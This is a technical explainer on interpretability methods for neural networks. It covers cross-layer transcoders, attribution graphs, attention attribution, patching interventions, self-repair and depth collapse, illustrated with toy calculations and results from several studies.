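Zhuo and colleagues define *completeness* as the average explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. In the example, the output gets all of its input from the token and the feature, and the feature gets half of its input from the token. The feature's influence is 0.8, so completeness is (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or 0.78.

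Both scores use edges that already sum a feature's contributions across layers. Suppose a target has two inputs. The cross-layer feature contributes 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4 through three layers, and another feature contributes 1.2 through a single layer. The cross-layer feature's contributions also sum to 1.2, so each feature gets half of the influence. Taking absolute values before summing would give the cross-layer feature 2.0 out of 3.2, or 62.5%.

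Each layer has its own error nodes, so errors of opposite sign at two layers both count in full. The same is true of the features in a per-layer transcoder's graph. Only a CLT feature's effects can cancel across layers before the absolute values are taken, which makes the feature look less influential than the errors. This cancellation would usually lower a CLT's replacement score, so it is unlikely to explain why CLTs score higher than per-layer transcoders.

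Summing a feature's contributions across layers into a single edge affects which parts of the graph a reader sees. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. On one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. If an edge's contributions through different layers nearly cancel, pruning will usually remove it, however large the separate contributions are.

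### Credit for each pair of layers in a vision transformer

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* separates the contributions of different layers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The models in this study also have a class token, which collects information about the whole image and whose final vector is used for classification.

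In a CLT, the layer-1 features contribute D₁₃·z₁ to the reconstructed MLP output at layer 3, which is m̂₃. The study scores this contribution by how far it points along the whole reconstruction:

score₁₃ = (D₁₃·z₁) · m̂₃ / ‖m̂₃‖²

The scores of all the source layers add up to 1, because their contributions add up to m̂₃. A negative score means that a layer's contribution opposes the rest.

An edge adds up the layers where one feature writes, whereas the score divides one layer's output among the layers where the features read. The score also combines all the features of a source layer and averages over tokens and images, so it doesn't show contributions that cancel within a source layer.

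The researchers trained CLTs on two 12-layer versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using three image datasets. For the version with larger patches, they also trained per-layer transcoders. They then replaced all 12 MLPs, either for the class token alone or for every token, and measured how often CLIP still chose the correct label:

| Dataset | Original | Class token, per-layer | Class token, CLT | All tokens, per-layer | All tokens, CLT |
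|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.40% | 61.74% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.22% | 43.36% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.46% | 80.86% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

For patches, each layer's own features accounted for most of its output, but for the class token, the credit was spread over many layers. Several early layers scored at least as high as the last layer's own features. The researchers conclude that the class token gathers information throughout the network.

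The per-layer transcoders make that conclusion less secure. By design, they assign all of an MLP's output to features of the same layer, yet they replaced the class token's MLPs almost as well as the CLT did. Two replacements of nearly equal quality therefore assign credit in opposite ways. The CLTs in this comparison used TopK, which does not penalize extra decoders. If early features can predict what a late MLP writes, nothing in the training objective favors using late features instead. The scores show that the late output is predictable from early layers, but the late MLP may still compute it from information that arrived at layers in between.

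To check the scores, the researchers removed contributions from the reconstruction of the last MLP's output. For each image, they removed either the source layer with the highest score or all but the top four. These are the results for all tokens:

| Dataset | Full CLT | Without the top layer | Top four layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31% | 59.68% | 59.96% |
| COCO | 43.26% | 42.98% | 43.02% |
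| ImageNet-100 | 80.54% | 74.94% | 80.56% |

On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring layer lowered performance by 5.6 percentage points, while keeping only the top four layers did not lower it. The researchers take this as evidence that the scores are faithful. On CIFAR-100, however, keeping only the top four lowered performance almost as much as removing the top one, and on COCO neither change made much difference.

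The test is also easy to pass. A layer's score is its share of the reconstruction, so removing the highest-scoring layer will usually damage the reconstruction a lot. Removing a randomly chosen layer would have been a useful comparison. The removals change only the CLT's sum, not the original MLP, so they can't show which earlier layers that MLP depends on.

### Tracing a concept instead of an output

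An attribution graph normally ends at a possible next token, but the same method can trace any number that depends linearly on the residual stream. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the score of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the residual stream at one layer. The score is θ · h, where θ is the probe's direction and h is the residual stream at that layer.

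One example is a report that quotes a toxic message and continues in neutral language. The model may predict "removed" as the next word. An ordinary graph would explain that word but not how the model recognised the message as toxic.

In the edge formula, θ replaces the target's encoder vector, and the sum stops where the probe reads. In the earlier example, the feature would contribute 1.6 to a probe after the second layer and 1.2 to a probe after the third. If both probes use the same direction and no attention is involved, the difference between these values is the third layer's contribution.

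Palit and colleagues used CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they chose the layer where the average score rose most steeply. They then built one graph for the probe and another for the next token, and removed the features found in only one of the graphs or in both. For Gemma, the results for two of the concepts were:

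| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 0% | 41.87 | 0% |
| In the probe graph only | 41.28 | 0% | 29.84 | 25% |
| In the token graph only | 101.82 | 100% | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.50 | 38% | 2.93 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features that support the concept and those that determine the next word are largely separate. For truthfulness, most of the score depends on features that appear in both graphs. On Llama, removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged, so the separation there worked in only one direction.

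Part of the separation may follow from the set-up. A feature after the probe's layer can't change the probe's score, so if the token graph included such features, removing them would leave the score unchanged.

Palit and colleagues also used 35 properties of the probe graphs to predict the accuracy of the probe at each layer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the real accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. Accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few nodes held most of the influence. But the team held out individual layers of a concept rather than whole concepts, and neighbouring layers probably have similar graphs and accuracies, so the high correlation is little evidence that the predictions would work for a fifth concept.

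### What frozen attention leaves uncredited

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show that a head moved information from one token to another but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally".

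That is true but unhelpful, because it leaves out why the heads attended to "Sally". They did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" earlier, and "Aunt" has just appeared again. This is *induction*, one of the best-understood behaviours of attention. The first "Aunt" gets no credit for directing attention to "Sally", since its effect passes through the attention pattern.

The graphs for other prompts have the same gap. When 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model identified B as correct. The graphs in *DifFRACT* have the same limitation for image generation.

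The omission also affects how credit is assigned across layers. An early feature could determine the output by controlling what a head at layer 10 attends to, yet the graph would have no edge for that effect.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a score computed from the residual stream at both. If h_q is the stream at the position that attends (the query) and h_k the stream at the position it may attend to (the key), the score is

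score = h_q · W · h_k

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, one feature from each position. A query feature with activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and a key feature with activation aⱼ and direction vⱼ, contribute

aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢ · W · vⱼ)

Credit goes to pairs of features, because neither feature in a pair contributes without the other. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one attention head has 10,000 pairs. There are also terms for constants and reconstruction errors.

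Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this calculation to attribution graphs. They also needed to know which heads each edge depends on. Cross-layer features make this difficult because information passing between features several layers apart can go through a different head, or none, at every layer. With 16 heads per layer, five layers allow 17⁵ combinations, about 1.4 million, before counting token positions.

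For this purpose, the team therefore replaced CLTs with a separate SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge now crosses only one layer, and its attention part is a sum with one term per head. However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the graph again has separate features at every layer. Researchers must currently choose between merging a feature across layers and dividing its effect among attention heads.

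On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method filled in most of the missing steps. At the first "Sally", some heads matched query features for first names with key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and retrieved "Sally". When the team suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" only in the computation of these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

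This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When the team held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. Kamath and colleagues suggest that later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending, so the credit for one attention step may be spread over several layers.

A head converts its scores for all positions into shares of attention that add up to 1, so each position's share also depends on the other positions' scores. If two positions have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets about 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, each gets 50%. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" can therefore require explaining why it did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, but they have to look for the important competing positions by hand.

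The number of pairs may be less of a problem than it seems. On one example text, *Interactions between crosscoder features* found that one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other. The paper also separates each feature's average contribution from the part specific to the text, which distinguishes a head's general preference for certain tokens from its response to a particular query. Heads can also rely on several pairs at once. For a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found one interaction based on the word "Mary" and another based on names of aunts and uncles, with little interaction between the two.

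Other groups look for features designed for attention instead of reusing features from a general dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that one part of the model writes to a token and that later cause a head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features in the space where queries and keys interact, and reports how much of each attention score those features leave unexplained. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layers with sparse units. Combining these units with transcoders gave a clear graph of induction, but in a two-layer model that was too simple to show much else.

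*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights alone to calculate how strongly each feature, as a query, would attend to every other feature as a key in the next layer. This identifies features that may specialise in directing or attracting attention. As with virtual weights, the weakness is that two features can have a high score without ever appearing in the same text.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that most attention weights become exactly zero. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting graphs are much smaller, but they describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may distribute the computation among its heads differently.

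## Testing per-layer credit by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are only hypotheses about the original network. Researchers test them by changing a feature in the original network and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. If the feature writes to one layer, they change what it writes there and let the rest of the network run. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and in the original network some of the earlier writes may have caused later ones.

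### Counting an effect twice

The parallel and amplifying networks described earlier show the problem using only two layers and an input of strength x = 1. In both, layer 1 adds 1 to the coordinate y. Layer 2 adds another 1, either because it reads x (parallel) or because it reads y and adds that value again (amplifying). In both networks y ends at 2, and one CLT feature with a decoder of length 1 at each layer fits both.

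Suppose an experimenter wants to double the feature, so that each MLP writes 2 and y ends at 4. The obvious method, adding the feature's decoder vector at each layer as the network runs, overshoots in the amplifying network because layer 2 already responds to the addition at layer 1, and the second addition counts that effect again. Layer 1 writes 1 and the experimenter adds 1, so y is 2. Layer 2 reads this and writes 2 instead of its usual 1, which brings y to 4. The experimenter then adds another 1, and y ends at 5.

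Removing the feature goes wrong in the same way. Subtracting the decoder vector at both layers leaves y at −1 instead of 0. The error grows with depth. If two more layers each added the full current value of y, doubling the feature should raise the final value by 8, but adding the decoder vectors during the run would raise it by 20.

In the parallel network, the obvious method gives the right answer. An experimenter would therefore have to know how the layers are connected to tell whether the method is reliable, but the experiment is usually meant to reveal those connections. Changing the decoder at only one layer avoids this problem, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it tests only part of an edge that sums the effects of several layers.

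### Constrained patching

*Constrained patching* takes two passes through the original network. On the first pass, the experimenter records the output of every MLP. On the second, the experimenter chooses a last layer for the intervention and, up to that layer, replaces each MLP's output with the recorded value plus some multiple of the feature's decoder vector. After that layer, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual. Attention patterns stay fixed at their first-pass values throughout the second pass.

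These are the final values of y when the experimenter tries to double the feature in the two networks:

| Method | Amplifying | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 2 |
| Decoder added at each layer during the run | 5 | 4 |
| Constrained patching, last layer 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Constrained patching, last layer 2 | 4 | 4 |

Constrained patching through layer 2 gives the intended value in both networks because layer 2 can't respond to the change at layer 1. If patching stops at layer 1, layer 2 can respond, and it adds an extra 1 on its own in the amplifying network but not in the parallel one. Patching only through layer 1 can therefore distinguish the two networks, even though their original MLP outputs could not.

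The method blocks all indirect effects within the layers it patches. If a patch covers layers 1 to 5 and excites another feature at layer 3, that feature can't change what the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 write, because the experimenter has fixed their outputs. A patch through the last layer would fix every MLP and leave no response to test, but a shorter patch leaves out the feature's later decoders. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

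### Iterative patching

*Iterative patching* lets the effects of changing a feature spread within the range. The experimenter recomputes the CLT features at each later layer in the range from the altered residual stream, so their values and outputs can change. At the end of the range, the experimenter puts the resulting residual stream back into the original network, which runs the remaining layers.

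Suppose feature A at layer 1 excites feature B at layer 2, and the patch suppresses A through layer 3. Constrained patching keeps B's original contribution to the MLP outputs at layers 2 and 3. Iterative patching reduces B's activation, so B contributes less to both outputs.

That second result depends on the CLT being right. Within the range, the CLT determines how features respond, and repeated encoding and decoding can compound its errors. If the CLT omits a connection that the original network uses, iterative patching omits it too. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing graphs, because it makes a more precise change and the original network determines the response after the range.

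### Some predictions come true automatically

Constrained patching nearly guarantees that a direct edge between two features will pass the test, because the patch adds the same decoder vectors that the edge sums, and the experimenter measures the target with the same encoder vector that the edge uses. If the patch ends at the target's layer, the measured effect is certain to agree with the edge.

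If the graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. The real test is whether C also weakens, because that happens only if the original network also has the connection from B to C.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In their graph, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. The change in the last digit fits the graph, although it is not obvious why the model answered 98 in particular.

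Ameisen and colleagues suppressed 18L's features for "Group" in the prompt that the model normally completes with "DAG". They report that the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, while that of "ADA" rose to 85%. The features for "Digital" and "Analytics" remained to support the letters D and A.

Both experiments support the broad outline of a graph more than its individual edges. The team usually changed a group of related features at once and chose the last layer that gave the largest effect on the output. They also set features to the negative of their normal activation, because setting them to zero often had too little effect. At that strength, suppressing the single feature for "an acronym with A as its second letter" had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required five times the strength. The team suspects that its interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

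### Sweeping the last layer

Researchers can also use the choice of last layer as a measurement. In the "DAG" graph, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through features at layer 13 and later, which promote particular letters of an acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each "Analytics" feature from layer 1 up to a last layer that they varied between experiments.

Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. If the patch stops at layer 12, the acronym features can respond to the missing "Analytics" signal and pass the effect on to "DAG". Once the patch covers the layers where those features write, it fixes the MLP outputs there, and the indirect effect disappears. They report that interventions work best before the layers with the acronym features. They used a suppression ten times the normal activation and show the curves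 only as a plot for this one prompt.

Extending the patch by one layer adds the feature's own decoder at that layer and removes the MLP's response to the earlier changes. In the two-layer example, moving the patch's last layer from 1 to 2 leaves the amplifying network at 4, because the decoder adds as much as the MLP's response would have. The parallel network rises from 3 to 4, because its layer-2 MLP had no response to remove. If extending the patch through a layer doesn't change the result, the layer may be irrelevant, or it may amplify the feature by the amount the CLT has learned to add.

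A fall means that the MLP's response mattered more there than the feature's own decoder. In the "Analytics" case, the fall shows where other features take over the signal, and so by which layer the signal has to be in the residual stream. It doesn't show which earlier layer put the signal there. To find that layer, an experimenter could change the decoder at one layer at a time while holding the other MLPs in the range at their recorded outputs.

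### How well the predictions hold in general

For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original activation. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72. Each patch covered the source feature's own layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary.

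A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs show which features affect which others, but weaker evidence that they show how. Influence has no sign, so the team compared it with the absolute size of each change. A feature that raised its target when the graph predicted a fall would still count as a success. Some of the agreement also comes from direct edges, where the method nearly guarantees it.

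On the same 20 prompts, a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted this effect better than the feature's activation did. Influence also counts the indirect paths in a graph, so those paths contain real information about the network.

The most demanding test is the faithfulness test that Ameisen and colleagues also used to compare CLTs with per-layer transcoders. They changed the activations at one token position in both the original network and the local replacement model, either by altering an earlier feature or by adding a feature's encoder vector or a random direction. They then compared the resulting changes in the two models' activations. One layer later, these changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

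Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. The two figures are averages, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that most of the error one layer later is in the direction of the effect rather than its size.

The discrepancies compound in later layers. The direction gets gradually less accurate, and the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects the cause is normalisation, which the local replacement model holds fixed and the original network recomputes. Attention patterns were frozen in both models, so the test leaves out any errors from changes in attention.

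A CLT could also fail this test because a feature's activation at layer 1 determines what it writes at later layers, even if a change at layer 5 weakens the signal that later MLPs amplify. But this can't be the main reason for the errors, since per-layer transcoders did about equally well on direction.

### Direct and total effects

The *direct effect* of a component is the amount its own contribution to the residual stream adds to a token's score, with every other component held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in that score when an experimenter removes the component and lets everything after it change in response. The layers that appear to matter can be very different depending on which effect is measured.

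*The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured the total and direct effects of removing each attention layer of a language model. It reports that removing early layers had large total effects, because later layers depend on their outputs, but almost no direct effect. Removing the last layers had little effect beyond the direct effect, because few layers come after them.

Later layers compensated for much of the loss. Some attention layers contributed more to the correct token, and some MLPs that normally lower its score lowered it less. At layer 23, where the relation was strongest, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the altered network. The compensation was still incomplete, since after layer 13 it grew by less than one unit for each unit of direct effect lost.

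Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the same phenomenon for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If removing an attention head takes away a direct effect of 2 but the score falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. Self-repair appeared in several models, but it was incomplete and noisy.

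A middle layer can therefore have a large direct effect but a small total effect, while an early layer can have the reverse. Neither measure corrects the other, because the direct effect is what a layer contributes on a normal run, while the total effect is how much worse the output would be without the layer.

### Does the network repair itself?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components behind "self-repair" are already at work before anything is removed, rather than switching on when another component fails. A later component may normally oppose an earlier one in proportion to the earlier one's signal. Removing that signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

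Suppose an early neuron adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. Removing the early neuron's signal makes both contributions 0. The early neuron's direct effect falls by 3 but the score falls by only 2, so the formula gives a self-repair of 1, even though no other component has taken over the early neuron's function.

To distinguish this from a spare part, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The team set these neurons to a "dose" λ, where 1 is their normal activation, 0 is halfway between their activations on the two statements, and −1 is their activation on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component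 contributed to the verdict. A spare part would stay at its resting value until the signal had dropped far enough. A standing response would follow a line:

contribution = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the early neurons, and γ is negative for a component that opposes them. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

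Differences in dose also explain why methods of removing a component can give different results. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the halfway point is 3. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −3, which reverses the signal and triples its size rather than removing it. The large negative multiples that Ameisen and colleagues use raise a similar concern, since Ahmad and colleagues found that responses stopped following the line beyond a dose of −1.

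This evidence does not fully support the team's claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and most of the results come from one kind of question. They did find the same pattern in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line and all seven opposed the earlier signal. It is still unclear how much of the noisy self-repair on ordinary text works this way.

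*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads by removing a set of three main heads and measuring how much more important the remaining heads became. As a control, it searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main set in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these matched sets did not reveal the backups, so the paper concludes that the response depends on which circuit is missing and not on how badly the model is disturbed. This result could come from components that always counteract particular heads or from backups that detect when those heads are missing.

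Both 2026 studies suggest that normalisation is not the main cause of self-repair. Removing a component changes the length of the residual stream, and the rescaling that follows can strengthen everything else. Rushing and Nanda had identified this effect as one source of self-repair, but it explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components that Ahmad and colleagues checked. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their increase when normalisation was frozen, and they became easier to tell from other heads.

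A CLT's graph can account for a later MLP that regularly opposes a feature, but it can miss a backup that activates only when the feature is removed. If a later MLP subtracts 1 whenever an early feature adds 3, training can give that feature a decoder of −1 at the later layer. The feature's edge to the output is then 2, the same as its total effect. A backup is inactive on a normal run, so by default it has no node in the graph, and the graph will overstate how much the output depends on the feature. Constrained patching can also miss the backup, because a patch that covers the backup MLP holds it at its recorded output and prevents it from compensating.

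## When the objective rewards skipping a step the network takes

A CLT can reproduce the output of every MLP and still leave out a step that the network takes. Suppose features A produce features B in one layer, and features B produce features C in a later layer. A CLT may show A producing both B and C, with no link from B to C. Lange and colleagues argue that common training losses encourage this, and call the result depth collapse. ICML 2026 lists a paper version with the same claims, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

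### Why the shortcut is cheap

A CLT needs active features in the first layer because it has to reconstruct that layer's MLP output. Once a feature is active, giving it extra decoder vectors for later layers adds little or nothing to the sparsity penalty, unless the penalty sums the vectors' lengths. Activating a separate feature at a later layer adds much more. So if an early feature can predict a later MLP's output, training favours having it write to that later layer directly.

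A shallow network usually needs many more neurons than a deep one to compute the same function, which should push the CLT back towards the network's real steps. Lange and colleagues accept the principle but think that the decoders outweigh it because they add almost nothing to the loss. The loss also penalizes only active features, so a lookup table with a thousand entries, one of which is active on any given token, counts as one active feature.

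Dictionary size still limits how large such a table can get, but transcoders tend to use the capacity they have. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on a four-layer language model, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and the team confirmed that the larger dictionaries were mostly splitting broad features into narrower ones. This happened with both kinds of transcoder, so narrow features alone are not a sign of depth collapse.

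### A network with two known steps

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible combinations. The network has two MLP layers and no attention, and its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

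g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The difference a − b is 2, 0 or −2, so e is 1 only when a is true and b is false, and f is 1 only in the opposite case. If either is 1, a XOR b is true. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own coordinate in the residual stream.

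The team trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT's second layer read only e, f, g and h, and was active only on the four inputs where i is 1, so it recovered the second step. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in its second layer.

The CLT that the team analysed most closely used eight first-layer features, about two of which were active on a typical input. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they write i as well as the intermediate values. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel what the first four would otherwise write. Together, the eight features form a lookup table from inputs to outputs.

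Cutting the link between the layers shows that the CLT's account is wrong. If the second layer doesn't receive the first layer's output, its inputs e, f, g and h are all zero, and i is ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input. The CLT predicts that i won't change, because its first-layer features write i without using the second layer.

### What the shortcut saves

It is possible to calculate what the loss gains here, using simple dictionaries in place of the trained ones. Suppose that every active feature has an activation of 1, and leave out the standardisation that the team applied to the activations. Three dictionaries that all reconstruct both layers perfectly then have these average costs per input, in multiples of λ:

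| Dictionary | Active features | Concatenated length | Summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for each neuron | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First layer as a lookup table, real second step | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Lookup table for both layers | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

The second dictionary has twelve first-layer features, one for each input on which at least one XOR is true. When both XORs are true, a single feature writes the two intermediate values that the network computes with two neurons. The third dictionary has the same twelve features, but the features for the four inputs that make the expression true also write i, so this dictionary needs no second-layer feature.

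A per-layer transcoder can also achieve the first reduction. Only the second, from 1.10 to 0.93, depends on cross-layer decoders, and it disappears if the penalty sums the decoder lengths. Even then, the penalty for skipping the step is no higher than for keeping it, so the objective still doesn't favor the real circuit.

### Is a toy with 16 inputs a fair test?

With only 16 inputs, a lookup table is easy to build. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has so many possible inputs that such tables may be infeasible, and the CLT may have to represent intermediate steps. This seems right for most text, but the CLT might still skip steps on passages that recur word for word, such as licences and famous quotations, because a few features can cover them.

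Attention also limits the shortcut. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one token position, so it can't respond to another token until an attention head has brought in the information. It can skip steps between two MLPs at the same position, but it can't move information between positions as a head does. The toy model has no attention and all four inputs are present from the start, so skipping a step is unusually easy there.

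In discussion of the work, one reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the function and asked whether the missing step mattered. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to show researchers how the original network solved the task, and this network uses two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on numbers other than +1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

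The suggested test might not separate the two dictionaries. Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 and multiply it by 1.5. In the real network, e and g become 2, so i becomes 3. JumpReLU features without bias terms grow in proportion to their input, so a CLT lookup feature that used to write 1 to i now writes 1.5. A PLT with one feature per neuron would write 1.5 to both e and g, and its second layer, which has learned to halve their sum, would also write 1.5 to i. Both dictionaries would therefore wrongly predict 1.5 for i, even though only the CLT skips a step.

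The disagreement is therefore partly about which predictions matter. There is little reason to prefer the PLT here for forecasting outputs, but there is for predicting what happens after part of the network is disabled, because the CLT wrongly predicts that cutting the link will have no effect.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

No one knows the true circuits of a large language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for side effects their theory predicts. If CLTs move computation into early features, early layers should have more active features than late ones.

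They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text, 10,000 features per layer and a target of 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers jointly on a summed loss so that the PLTs, like the CLTs, could have more active features in some layers than in others. The first layer of the CLTs often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number at every layer.

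The joint training makes this a good control, which rules out the explanation that GPT-2's first layer just needs more features. But a CLT that merged features correctly would also be more active in early layers. If ten layers really compute one feature together, a CLT lists it once, at the first of the ten, while PLTs list it ten times. Uneven activity shows that the CLT uses its cross-layer decoders, but not whether they replace repeated writes or intermediate steps.

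The pattern may also depend on the model. Zhuo and colleagues found that early layers of Qwen3-8B got more features than their difficulty explained, but the middle of the network had the most features.

The second test used attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, with an existing CLT and the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) from Gemma Scope. The prompts were memorised texts, hand-written examples and sentences from the internet (60 according to the text, but 45 according to the plot's caption). For each graph, the team added up the positive edges from features in each layer and calculated the cumulative share of the total, starting from the first layer. With the PLTs, this share rose roughly linearly with depth, whereas with the CLT, layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all of the total.

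Part of this difference follows from how the two dictionaries assign credit. When a CLT feature at layer 0 writes to the outputs of twenty later MLPs, the measure credits all of those writes to layer 0. On the Copenhagen prompt, merging the chain of repeated features would move credit to the start of the network even if it removed only repetition. The two dictionaries also come from different teams, so differences in size and training may contribute. Splitting each edge by the layer where the feature writes would make the comparison fairer.

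### Two accounts of a software licence

The MIT licence, used for much free software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with close to 100% probability. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both dictionaries and got two different explanations.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes every form of the word "sell" and gets its input from features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, along with some direct connections from the licence's own words. The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs, gets its input from the verbs in the list, and promotes more such verbs, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". The team concludes that the model's prediction comes mostly from its general knowledge of language, and that a few memorised associations correct it.

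The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The team found no counterpart to the present-tense group. From this graph alone, a researcher would conclude that the model had memorised the text.

To check that the present-tense features were real, the team generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. When the team set the features to −0.7 times their normal strength on the licence, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence with a similar list, the same change shifted the model's predictions towards words such as "publishing", "printing"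 and "licensing".

The results on other texts are stronger evidence of a separate step than the steering results. A CLT could reasonably absorb an intermediate feature into an earlier licence feature if the two always occurred together, but the tests on other texts show that they don't. The two features the team steered are in layers 22 and 25, close to the end of a 26-layer model. Weakening a direction that favours present-tense verbs so near the output could change the verb form regardless of how the network normally arrives at "sell".

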